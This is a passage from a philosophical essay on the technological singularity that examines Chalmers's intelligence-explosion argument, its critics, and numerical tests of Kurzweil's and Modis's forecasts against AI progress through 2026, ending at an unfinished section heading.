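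Thorstad also expects the gains to shrink, because good ideas get harder to find. He cites economists who calculate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law held through those years only because firms put in far more money and labor. Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a program's work but not the remaining tenth, the program can never run more than ten times faster. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

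These points weaken the fastest scenarios most. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months and approaches infinity at eighteen months. Chalmers needs much less, since the thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. He could also reply to the semiconductor figures that chip firms had to hire scarce human researchers, whereas a company with capable AI researchers could run thousands of copies. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. AI is therefore already helping to design its successors, but nobody has shown that its contributions will grow faster than the problems get harder.

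Chalmers can also restate the argument without the word "intelligence," which helps against critics such as Negarestani, who deny that intelligence is an amount. The restatement requires an ability, G, that makes a system better at building systems with even more of G, and a second ability, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises enough. Programming is a candidate for G, and skill in scientific reasoning for H. Whether an ability would rise along with programming has to be judged case by case. Chalmers finds this easier to believe of scientific ability than of happiness, and he doubts that intelligence, on some measures, would correlate with wisdom. Negarestani could accept all this and still say that a mind had not grown in the way he cares about.

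### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using an ability they have to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, but a natural ceiling on intelligence would instead make one of the premises false, because the ability would be missing. If a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence, the qualification "barring defeaters" would make the argument empty.

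Chalmers divides defeaters into two kinds. Situational defeaters are bad circumstances, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters are a lack of desire to go on, or a successful effort to stop others. People might decide that superintelligence is too dangerous and ban the research. The machines might also lose interest, either because their designers made them that way or because they saw that building their own replacements was not in their interest. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason why superintelligence might never arrive.

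Chalmers's argument doesn't require history to have a purpose. It doesn't require necessity either, since people can choose to stop the process. The conclusion follows necessarily from the premises, but that doesn't make the event itself unavoidable. Chalmers does assume a direction, because he expects people's ability to understand and simulate brains to keep growing. He doesn't assume convergence, the last of the four claims that critics call teleology. But anyone who wants to drop the words "barring defeaters" has to add it, by explaining why someone will always be willing to take the next step.

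Chalmers lists the end of disease and the end of the human race among the possible results of an intelligence explosion, and declines to say whether it would be good or bad. Löwith's question to believers in progress, who guarantees the good outcome, does not apply to him because he does not promise one. Critics who want to reject his version of the forecast have to show that one of its premises is false or poorly supported.

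### Bostrom's conditions and Dafoe's rivals

Bostrom had already made the arrival of posthuman beings conditional on continued progress and on the technical possibility of superintelligence. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he asks how fast the change would be once it began. He treats the speed of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving a system divided by how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles while the difficulty stays the same, the speed doubles. The formula includes no goal of history, and whether it predicts an explosion depends on the values of effort and difficulty.

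Thorstad is not persuaded by Bostrom's reasons for expecting favorable numbers. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, engineers build the first working simulation of a human brain and soon find ways to simplify it and run it faster. Thorstad agrees that the first improvements might come quickly, but he sees no reason to expect them to continue until they produce superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom himself expects this method to reach diminishing returns.

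Neither Bostrom's formula nor Chalmers's premises explain why people would keep putting in the effort. The political scientist Allan Dafoe offered a general explanation for technology in 2015. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as an accusation, and Dafoe wanted to recover what was sound in it. He argued that how far technological change is determined depends on the scale. A historian who follows one invention closely finds choices and accidents throughout, but over centuries and across many societies, military and economic competition narrows the range of outcomes. Societies that adopt more powerful technologies tend to conquer or outgrow those that don't, and the rest copy the winners to survive. Like the human thumb, the result can look planned even if nobody planned it.

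In Japan, this mechanism pushed the country toward the same technology as everyone else only once it had a foreign competitor. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, Japan faced little foreign pressure for more than two centuries and let its gun industry decline. After American warships arrived in 1853, its leaders rushed to acquire modern weapons.

Dafoe's account gives a reason to expect that motivational defeaters will often fail, and it is a convergence argument in the proper sense. But it doesn't show that the result will be good, because competition favors whatever wins, and rivals can drive each other into an arms race that all of them would have preferred to avoid. Kurzweil needs a further argument to show that the survival of powerful technologies leads to a future worth wanting.

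### Replies from both sides

Philosophers, AI researchers and others, including Kurzweil, wrote commentaries on Chalmers's article. In his reply, *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four contributors who firmly endorsed the singularity, eleven who leaned toward it, three who were mildly skeptical and seven who rejected it. Only three of those seven examined his premises in detail.

One commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, argued that a series of shrinking improvements can go on forever and still approach a limit. Chalmers replied that he had ruled this out by definition, since each machine in his series must exceed the last by at least a fixed amount. This reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether anyone could build such a series. Chalmers admitted that he had no decisive argument, and was disappointed that none of the commentators had concentrated on the proportionality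 thesis. He added that speed and numbers might be enough even if machines soon reached the limit of clever design. He imagined a system that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project's scientists did in years.

The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising IQ scores and economic growth would produce superintelligence anyway. Chalmers calculated that IQ scores, which had been rising by about three points a decade, would rise by 90 points over 300 years at that rate. That might make people as intelligent as AI+, but it would not put them nearly as far above today's geniuses as those geniuses are above mice.

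Frank Tipler, the physicist who proposed the Omega Point, also thought Chalmers had claimed too little, and argued that the laws of physics make the singularity inevitable. In his view, a universe that expanded forever would violate quantum mechanics, because its black holes would eventually evaporate. The universe must therefore collapse, and something intelligent must steer the collapse to keep it from breaking the second law of thermodynamics. Nothing made of carbon could survive long enough to do this, so artificial intelligence must exist. Chalmers left the physics to physicists, though he expected most of them to dispute several steps. He also found gaps that don't depend on the physics. Tipler's argument had not ruled out that a living thing not based on carbon could steer the collapse, or that a machine no more intelligent than a person could.

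Tipler also held that the singularity would be good. He rejected the distinction between facts and values, and claimed that rationality contains an ethics that would prevent the machines from destroying humanity. This restores the necessity and the happy ending that Chalmers had left out. But that ethics needs a separate defense, because Tipler's physics alone gives no reason to expect the machines to be kind.

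### Searle and Dreyfus on what machines lack

Other philosophers reject the first premise, or deny that it means what it seems to. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rulebook to choose which symbols to pass back. His answers are so good that the people outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Fisher and Severini count him among those who think intelligence can only be biological, which slightly overstates his view. Searle allowed that an artificial device could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he denied that a program alone could supply them.

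Chalmers disagrees with Searle about minds, but for this argument he sets the dispute aside by measuring intelligence only by behavior. A machine that designs weapons or cures diseases will change the world whether or not it understands anything. Searle's argument doesn't imply that any task is beyond a computer, so the success of language models neither refutes nor supports it. His argument still matters a great deal for uploading and for Kurzweil's claim that the universe will wake up.

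Hubert Dreyfus, whose objection to early AI Lyotard borrowed, made predictions about how well AI would perform. He argued that common sense is mostly know-how, which depends on having a body, interests and long practice, and which cannot be written down as facts and rules. In *The Singularity of AI*, Ullrich (2023) revives this argument in response to AI such as ChatGPT and concludes that AI is nowhere near human intelligence and never will be.

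By late 2026 this was no longer safe to say. Language models handle most everyday common sense in conversation, and they often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have no body or childhood, so these abilities don't require a body. Dreyfus was right about the method, however. Attempts to write common sense down as rules largely failed, and the programs that succeeded learned from an enormous number of examples. His point about bodies remains stronger for physical work, at which machines are less reliable. Ullrich has another argument, which doesn't depend on how well computers perform. He worries that people who take the computer as their model of intelligence will come to see themselves as disembodied calculators, and better computers could make that more likely.

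In a 2012 essay, Dreyfus criticized the forecasters' reasoning instead. He borrowed the term "first-step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel for the belief that an early success begins a continuous path to the goal. His brother Stuart compared it to thinking that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. The warning is fair, and researchers in the 1960s needed it, but it doesn't identify the obstacle ahead and becomes less persuasive as successes accumulate. It now applies best to Chalmers's third premise, because even a machine that matches people at everything would be weak evidence that dozens of further generations will each improve on the last.

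### A matter of faith?

The logician Selmer Bringsjord attacked the argument with the mathematics of computation. He thinks human minds can do more than any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of what an ordinary computer can do. He also argues that no machine at the Turing machine's level can create one above it, so ordinary AI could never reach the human level, let alone pass it.

Chalmers found little reason to believe that human minds have powers beyond ordinary computation. If they do, those powers are part of nature, and engineers might learn to use them in an artificial system. Otherwise, the minds of a mouse and Einstein both fall within the range of ordinary computation, and nothing suggests that Einstein's is near the top of that range.

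In 2012 Bringsjord and two co-authors made a different charge, that belief in the singularity rests on faith. They compared the singularity with Christian miracles, which are also momentous, unseen and distant in time. Some Christian thinkers have defended miracles with arguments or historical evidence, while others, known as fideists, believe without either. Bringsjord and his colleagues found no adequate argument for the singularity from either pure reason or experience, so they classed its believers as fideists, though they did not say that it would never happen.

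Vernor Vinge answered that pure reason is of little use outside mathematics and nobody can run an experiment on the future. Planners can still describe several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind entrepreneurs having a little faith, since some would never try anything new without it.

Bringsjord's group was right that the first premise is not certain, but Chalmers had not said it was. He gave human-level AI a better than even chance this century, and a person can hold such a belief on ordinary grounds, as a farmer does about next year's harvest. The charge does fit anyone who calls the singularity inexorable, as Kurzweil did in 2005. Bringsjord's group also said what would have impressed them, which was a system that could take a simple function in mathematical notation and write a program to compute it. Language models now do this routinely, so a believer who had named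 the same milestone in 2012 would have evidence by now.

### Should academics discuss it at all?

Chalmers complained in his article that philosophers and scientists had mostly left the singularity to internet forums and popular books. Some commentators on the article thought this neglect was justified. McDermott considered environmental catastrophe and nuclear war more urgent, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said the same of society's dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a subject can matter without being the most important one. He thought that if the chance of a singularity within a century were only 1 percent, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it, which would leave millions free to work on the environment.

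The computer scientist Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, accused critics of trying to make the debate itself illegitimate. He thought many of them were attacking the plots of films. He argued that serious writers on the subject worry that a powerful machine might be indifferent to people, not that it would hate them. He also blamed the word "singularity," which covers both the arrival of superintelligent machines, which writers usually warn about, and the improvement of human minds by technology, which they usually hope for. This distinction helps explain how Kurzweil, who merges the two, can treat the machines' success as ours.

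Eden conceded that some accounts of the singularity are incoherent. He was less careful when he reported that nobody at the conference sessions he organized thought the risks of AI should be ignored, since people who consider a subject worthless seldom attend conferences about it.

In practice, academics have treated the singularity as worth debating. The Australian National University's research page for *The Singularity* lists 427 citations of Chalmers's original article, which indicates attention rather than agreement, since many people cite articles they disagree with. Although Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis is plainly false, he argued against it in a leading philosophy journal, partly because it had helped to draw charitable money away from global health. Fisher and Severini partly blame universities for the quality of the earlier debate. They argue that historians and social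 scientists dismissed large questions about technology and so left them to people with no training in history.

### Do surveys bring the old story back?

Fisher and Severini doubt that the cautious writers have broken with Kurzweil. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Kurzweil's and Vinge's reasoning and relied on surveys in which AI experts estimated when machines would reach human level, concluding that they probably would by the middle of the century. Fisher and Severini argue that if the experts had already absorbed the idea of the singularity, the surveys only repeated it in a form that looked scientific.

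They have some evidence that the sample was slanted. In the more recent poll, only 31 percent of those invited replied, and about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences the pollsters had run. People who think human-level AI is a silly topic probably ignored the invitation. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, who carried out the poll, acknowledged this problem.

That establishes a risk of bias, but not that the respondents reasoned as Kurzweil does. When Geraci visited Carnegie Mellon, many roboticists said they had never discussed such ideas, which suggests that the ideas were less widespread than Fisher and Severini suppose. The poll also included a separate group of the most cited AI researchers, who were not chosen for attending a conference. Thorstad reports that the median member of this group gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. Bostrom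 could therefore have excluded all the conference attendees and still written "by mid-century." To find out whether the estimates come from a worldview, someone would have to ask the experts for their reasons, or compare those who had read Kurzweil with those who hadn't.

An inherited estimate may still be accurate, but agreement among the experts who inherited it is weaker evidence. If a hundred people all took their date from the same book, their answers count as one source, and a reader should be less confident in the date than the size of the survey suggests. This is a reason to widen the range of plausible dates in both directions. Enthusiasm for the singularity should have made the experts expect progress too soon, yet AI has advanced faster since those surveys than most forecasters expected. If there was a bias toward early dates, some other error more than offset it.

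Fisher and Severini also object to making "technology" the subject of a sentence. They say some authors give up the idea that the universe has a goal but then write as if technology had a will of its own. Their example is Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, but Chalmers does this to some extent too. He supports his second premise partly by referring to "the way that computer technology always advances," although computers advance only if people pay for the work. His wording is easy to fix, because a reader can replace the phrase with a claim about firms and their customers, and the motivational defeaters already allow for the possibility that those people will stop.

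They also overstate what a believer has to prove. They say anyone who thinks human-level AI is on the horizon must show that nonbiological intelligence is possible and recognizable, that history will keep following the same long-term pattern, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Chalmers needs to show only the first, which he makes easier by judging machines on behavior. He doesn't need the other two because he doesn't extrapolate from past trends and allows centuries for the first step. Someone who derives a near date from a long historical trend, as Kurzweil does, must show all three.

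Their most important point is still that belief in the forecast helps to make it true by driving a race to be first. Chalmers came across this reasoning when he discussed his argument with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy. One question was whether the United States might try to prevent human-level AI from being created because of the danger. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that another country got there first.

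The officers' reasoning removes a motivational defeater, so a forecast that persuades enough people becomes more likely to come true. But belief in the forecast can also make it less likely to come true. The West Point group assumed that a rival would go ahead, and a treaty that both sides could verify would remove the reason for that assumption. Someone who expects superintelligence and fears it has a strong reason to work for such a treaty, which someone who thinks it impossible lacks.

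## Numerical tests of acceleration and of Kurzweil's forecasts

Even a forecast that helps to bring about its own outcome usually has a date, after which anyone can check it. Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions and many growth curves, so readers can check more of his claims than those of most philosophers of history. They can measure whether a quantity grew as he predicted, but much of the dispute over his figures is about which quantities deserve to be called progress, and measurement can't settle that.

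### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil gets his figure of 20,000 years of progress in this century by doubling the rate of progress every decade and applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The total is 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024), or 20,460 years.

That overstates what follows from his own assumption, because the rate climbs throughout each decade and reaches the closing value only at the end. Integrating the continuously rising rate, 2^(t/10), from t = 0 to t = 100 gives (10 / ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,760 years. Using each decade's opening rate gives a lower limit.

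| How each decade counts | Twentieth century | Twenty-first century |
|---|---|---|
| At its closing rate | 20 years | 20,460 years |
| Continuously | 14.4 years | 14,760 years |
| At its opening rate | 10 years | 10,230 years |

In every row the later century has 1,024 times as much progress as the earlier one, since ten doublings separate them. Kurzweil put the twentieth century at 25 years of progress in 2001, but at 20 in his 2004 statement of the law. An anniversary collection of his essays, *celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), includes both figures. He also says that a century's worth of progress will fit into 25 years, which again uses closing rates (20 + 40 + half of 80). The continuous count gives 30 years.

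Critics have made mistakes with the doubling too. *Appendix L*, the online appendix that found an implicit goal in Kurzweil's history, tries to show that the doubling leads to absurd results. It starts with intervals of fourteen and then seven years, and keeps halving them. After fifteen steps, or about 27 years, all the change of the twentieth century fits into about eight hours. But if the rate doubles every ten years, the intervals don't keep halving. On the continuous count, the first four blocks of 20 years' progress take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. The fifteenth takes about eleven months and ends after 44 years. Kurzweil invites the exaggeration by adding that the acceleration is itself accelerating, but his figure of 20,000 years doesn't include this further acceleration.

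A more serious difficulty is that nobody has defined a year of progress. Suppose that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every year, as Kurzweil believed in 2001. The same curve then gives roughly 10^30 years of progress in the century if we count added calculations per second, but exactly 100 if we count doublings. Kurzweil gets 20,000 by using a third unit, the time a major change of method takes, which requires somebody to decide which changes are major.

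The same thing happens outside computing. In the online discussion *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, one participant argued that cars had improved much less between the 1950s and 2011 than between the 1890s and the 1950s. Another replied that cars had kept getting safer. They disagreed about which improvements should count, so more data would not have settled the argument.

*How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010) limits the law to information technologies. Kurzweil says that razors don't follow it, and that progress in medicine used to be linear because it relied on accidental discoveries. The restriction is sensible, but it leaves little support for the figure of 20,000 years, which describes technical progress in general. Kurzweil expects other fields to speed up as they become information technologies. In an essay from around 2001, he predicted that within a decade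 medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year, but this did not happen.

### Modis and the milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, collected much of the data behind Kurzweil's countdown chart and has argued for two decades that Kurzweil misread it. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes how he assembled the data. He used fifteen lists of turning points in the history of the universe, only twelve of them independent. He had supplied the dates for one list himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. Some of the other material was also weak, including an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. The lists contained 302 events, which Modis grouped into 28 clusters, from the Big Bang to the Internet.

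To turn dates into amounts of change, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes all milestones are equally important, so a shorter gap means more change. On his dates, 123 years separate the industrial revolution from modern physics, and 45 years separate the cluster of DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy from the Internet. The formula implies that the later cluster brought 2.7 times as much change as the industrial revolution. This ratio comes entirely from the spacing of the dates, without any measurement of change in either period. If a historian added one milestone halfway through the longer gap, the ratio would fall by half.

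Modis himself raises the most damaging objection, which is that people are more aware of recent events than of distant ones. He concedes that this alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern." When someone told him that he should have included Facebook, he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what it was. Lanier similarly accused Kurzweil of choosing points to fit his curves. Consulting more experts doesn't solve the problem, because they live in the present too. A better test would compare lists that people drew up in different centuries. If writers in 1800 also listed great events as more frequent toward their own time, memory would explain the pattern better than a real acceleration in history.

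Modis fitted two curves to his 28 points, and they matched the past almost equally well. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The other curve, a bell shape that plots the growth rate of an S-curve, predicted the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Twenty years after his original study, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had not appeared.

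This counts against extending the chart forward, but Kurzweil had rejected that method in 2006. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs his 2045 date from the price of computing and spending on it, so the missing milestones don't affect that calculation.

The next milestone then came ten years earlier than Modis's own curve had predicted. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis counts AI as that milestone, and *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) dates it to 2023. In the 2026 article, he uses a new list of fourteen milestones that begins with fire, and expects the next one around 2050. In 2012 he put the fastest change in the mid-1990s, but he now puts it close to the arrival of AI.

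He fitted the new curve to thirteen milestones, all of which lie on its rising side, so the decline is entirely a forecast. By his dates, the shortest gap between milestones is the 28 years between the Internet and AI. These data don't yet show change slowing down, though it may well do so one day.

### Finding the ceiling

Modis's argument about S-curves doesn't depend on milestones. In the simplest model, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room left below a ceiling. At first there is so much room that the curve looks exponential. Even when growth has reached 13 percent of the ceiling, the corresponding exponential is only 15 percent higher. A forecaster who sees an exponential trend therefore can't tell from it whether the ceiling is ten times or a million times higher.

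Kurzweil agrees that there is a ceiling. Fisher and Severini report that he thinks he and Modis disagree only about when the curves will level off. Modis's case against him therefore depends on being able to locate ceilings in advance.

Modis has sometimes predicted correctly where growth would level off. From figures up to 1988, he estimated that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of all deaths in the United States, and it did in the mid-1990s. But in 2005 he concluded that American Internet use had reached its ceiling at about 72 percent of the population. Fisher and Severini put it at around 92 percent and still rising, though they note that Modis had called his forecast notional. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold before leveling off. Apple's M1 Max, released in 2021, had 57 billion, about eighteen times as many as the Intel chip that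 was his latest example.

Modis's work on world population shows how much a forecast depends on the period of data used. With figures since 1950, he gets an S-curve that levels off at about 9 billion people. With figures since the time of Christ, he gets a ceiling almost two hundred times higher, 1,750 billion, which the world would reach around 2700. He warns that the larger number is very uncertain.

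Fisher and Severini think the S-curve suits quantities with a built-in maximum, such as a percentage of the population. The history of technology has no known maximum, so a modeler who fits an S-curve to it assumes that growth will end. Kurzweil fits an exponential, which assumes that growth will continue, at least until late this century, when he expects computing to reach the limits of physics.

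### Harder ideas and Allen's objection

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, compares the growth that research produces with the effort that goes into it. It finds diminishing returns in farming and cancer research as well as in chip research, the case Thorstad cited against the intelligence explosion. Fisher and Severini cite the paper's estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years.

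At that rate, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth steady. Doubling the pace every decade, as Kurzweil predicts, would take about 3.4 times as much effort each decade. Fisher and Severini say that believers in rapid transformation would expect research productivity to double instead. Kurzweil's forecast doesn't require that, because he expects investors to keep spending more. But the estimate shows how quickly his curve would become unaffordable if all the researchers had to be human. Bloom and his colleagues used data from before AI did much research. A new estimate would have to count AI's work as effort too, and might find that output was rising rapidly while productivity continued to fall.

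Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made a related objection in October 2011, which AI Impacts sets out in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. They thought a detailed understanding by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously, because researchers had barely begun.

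In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read the 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. One is that the brain's design can't be hopelessly complicated, because it has to fit in the genome. An essay in the 2020 collection puts the genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million after compression, which is smaller than Microsoft Word. Kurzweil says the rest of the brain's complexity comes from random growth and learning. This is a fair point about the design's length, but a short design can still be very hard to understand.

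Developers succeeded by building language models largely from scratch and training them on enormous amounts of text, without first working out how the brain handles language. Neither Allen nor Kurzweil gave this approach enough weight. Allen was right that neuroscience would be slow, but he underestimated what engineers could do without it. Kurzweil was closer to right about how capable machines would become, although he expected brain research to supply much of the software.

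### Scoring the predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book made predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he scored 147 of its predictions for 2009. He rated 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct," 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant a prediction was only a few years from coming true, which he thought good enough because the book made its predictions by decade. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports an earlier self-assessment in which he counted 108 predictions in the same book.

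Outsiders were less impressed. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. *Assessing Kurzweil* explains that nine volunteers, recruited through LessWrong and a futurology forum, rated them in random order on a five-point scale from true to false. He later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers, who made 3,078 ratings. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

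| Who scored | Predictions for | Number | True or nearly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | About half |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% |

The difference for 2009 comes partly from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions. He counted his prediction that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewelry as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their shirts. He also credited himself with a prediction about displays that project images onto the eye, arguing that he had never said they would be common. A participant in the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that unclear wording can also hurt him, since readers may count against him a prediction he never meant to make. The volunteers are still the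 better guide, because they had less at stake and came from places where people tend to take such forecasts seriously.

Self-scoring also seems to inflate the measured accuracy of futurists who have no law of acceleration. *more on technological forecasting accuracy* describes another forecaster who checked his own team's predictions from the 1990s and rated 88 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Kurzweil's score of 86 percent is therefore little evidence for his theory in particular.

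The volunteers unanimously rejected five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls. Some readers suggested that he was right about what would happen but ten years early, and others that he expected everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In his 1999 book, he also predicted that by 2019 people would be starting to have relationships with automated companions and teachers. That was a stretch in 2019 but is now true for many people. Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true for many people in 2020 because of the pandemic, so their success is weak evidence for his law.

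Some of Kurzweil's forecasts were precise and accurate. In a book he wrote in the 1980s, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

Kurzweil suggests that his most important predictions are his curves. Around 2001, he expected that in about twenty years $1,000 would buy 20 million billion calculations per second, his estimate for a human brain. Adjusted for inflation, that sum would have bought Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card in late 2022. The card performs about 83 trillion standard calculations per second, roughly 240 times fewer than he expected. Even with the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses, it is about 30 times too slow. AI has nevertheless advanced at roughly the speed he predicted, which suggests the price of hardware was a less reliable guide to AI's progress than he thought.

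### How fast AI has moved

In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI. Only company leaders were too optimistic, and only slightly. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had passed that by July.

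Todd was more optimistic than most, but his forecast was still too low. He predicted that the best model would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September. On the hardest tier, the best score was about 5 percent in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6 percent on a revised version.

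These results don't by themselves show that progress is accelerating, because a forecaster who assumes too slow a pace will keep being surprised even if the true pace is steady. FrontierMath can't show acceleration for much longer either. Its scores can't exceed 100 percent, so they have to level off, as Internet use does, even if the models keep improving. Researchers then have to write a harder test, whose scores aren't in the same units.

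Other measures show uneven gains. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of professional forecasters led a team of the best bots by 20 points per question in spring 2025. By summer 2026 the lead had shrunk to 0.26 points, as Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Language models are less reliable at controlling a body. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis had them control a simulated humanoid robot in November 2026, the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

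Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI looks much more reasonable now than it did to most people in 2005. Whether he is right will depend partly on the standard used, because his current one covers thousands of fields, while tests such as FrontierMath each measure only one.

### What a correct forecast would support

If a machine does meet that standard in 2029, that would be good evidence that technological change has a direction and that Kurzweil judged its speed well. It would be weak evidence that the change was necessary, because an event can happen on schedule even though people could have prevented it.

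The best evidence for necessity would be cases in which people tried hard to stop a technology and failed. The world wars that Kurzweil cites aren't such cases, because the governments fighting them funded computing to break codes and calculate the paths of shells. Modis describes a closer case, nuclear power, which spread quickly in the 1970s before opposition from environmentalists slowed it considerably. Kurzweil could reply that a power station isn't an information technology, but building advanced AI also takes large sites and a great deal of electricity, which governments can refuse to allow.

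If the machine Kurzweil forecast for 2029 arrived on time, that would not show whether technological progress has a purpose, because people who believe the universe is trying to wake up and people who believe companies are trying to make money would both have predicted it.

Accurate forecasts would therefore not refute objections to Kurzweil's claims about purpose. Critics who also took the religious form of his story as a reason to expect no great change in machine intelligence are in a weaker position. The resemblance to prophecy was a good reason to ask for evidence, but on the evidence so far, people who expected rapid progress in AI have been more accurate than those who dismissed it.

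## Studies of how inevitability is claimed and what follows politically

Optimistic forecasts of AI may have proved accurate partly because investors believed them. An investor who expects machines to reach human level soon will pay for chips and researchers, and the machines then improve faster than they otherwise would. Fisher and Severini made a similar point about the race to be first. Other scholars have studied how companies and governments turn such forecasts into promises, and what they gain from those promises.

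### Promises that attract money

In 2009 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who study science and technology as social institutions, introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary." They define imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through science and technology. One person's vision qualifies only if officials or companies back it in public and other people come to share it.

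Jasanoff and Kim first compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented it as a dangerous force that a responsible government would contain, while South Korean officials presented it as a means of national development. Reactors work the same way in both countries, so the technology did not determine what each government promised to do with it.

Kurzweil's story becomes an imaginary in this sense if institutions adopt it, but not while it remains a personal philosophy. Institutional adoption would also provide evidence that somebody uses the story for legitimation, which the Lyotardian reading of Kurzweil lacked.

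Researchers in a related field, the sociology of expectations, study the effects a promise has before anyone can check it. A scientist who promises a result gets a grant, the grant attracts students, and rivals start similar projects to avoid falling behind. The scientist also gains authority to say what should come next. Once enough people depend on the promise, they treat it as something they have to deliver.

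Moore's law shows how this works. From the early 1990s the American semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out for suppliers how small chip parts would need to be in each coming period. A company that made equipment for chip factories could plan for that size, knowing its customers were doing the same. The regular curve that Kurzweil cites as evidence was therefore partly the result of engineers keeping to a schedule they had agreed on.

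Kurzweil's own circle provides another example. He helped start the Singularity Summit, a conference series. Through the 2010 meeting, two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, met Peter Thiel, who invested in their company. DeepMind later became Google's main AI laboratory.

A promise can attract money, people and equipment without supplying a method that works, though. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build "fifth-generation" computers, which were supposed to reason logically and converse in ordinary language. Britain and the United States responded by funding programs of their own, but the Japanese machines never did what their planners had hoped. Likewise, showing that a forecast served somebody's interests doesn't show that it was wrong.

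### When "if" turns into "now"

In 2007 the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann described how a forecast can come to be treated as more certain without any new evidence. He was writing about the ethics of nanotechnology and human enhancement, where authors often start with a hypothetical and end by demanding action. Suppose a philosopher writes that if people can one day upload their minds, then we must decide now what rights the uploads will have. The sentence starts by treating uploading as merely possible and ends by treating it as something that will happen and that we are late in preparing for.

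Nordmann objected to treating the condition as met when nobody had shown that it was likely to be. He also thought that people have limited attention for ethics, so attention to imaginary technologies leaves less for existing ones.

Rebecca Roache, a philosopher then at Oxford, replied in 2008 that if ethicists avoided speculation, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they were still deciding what to develop. She argued that some of the most important ethical projects would also become impossible. She thought ethicists should ask how to do the most good, which might mean working on a distant problem or a present one.

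Roache answers the complaint about attention better than the complaint about logic. People insure their houses without believing they will burn down, and we can likewise prepare for uploading while still treating it as an "if." Chalmers kept the "if" by writing "barring defeaters" into every premise. How much preparation makes sense depends on how likely the event is and how long preparing would take. Nordmann's warning is still useful when reading writers who leave out those two estimates.

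### Two chief executives on the future

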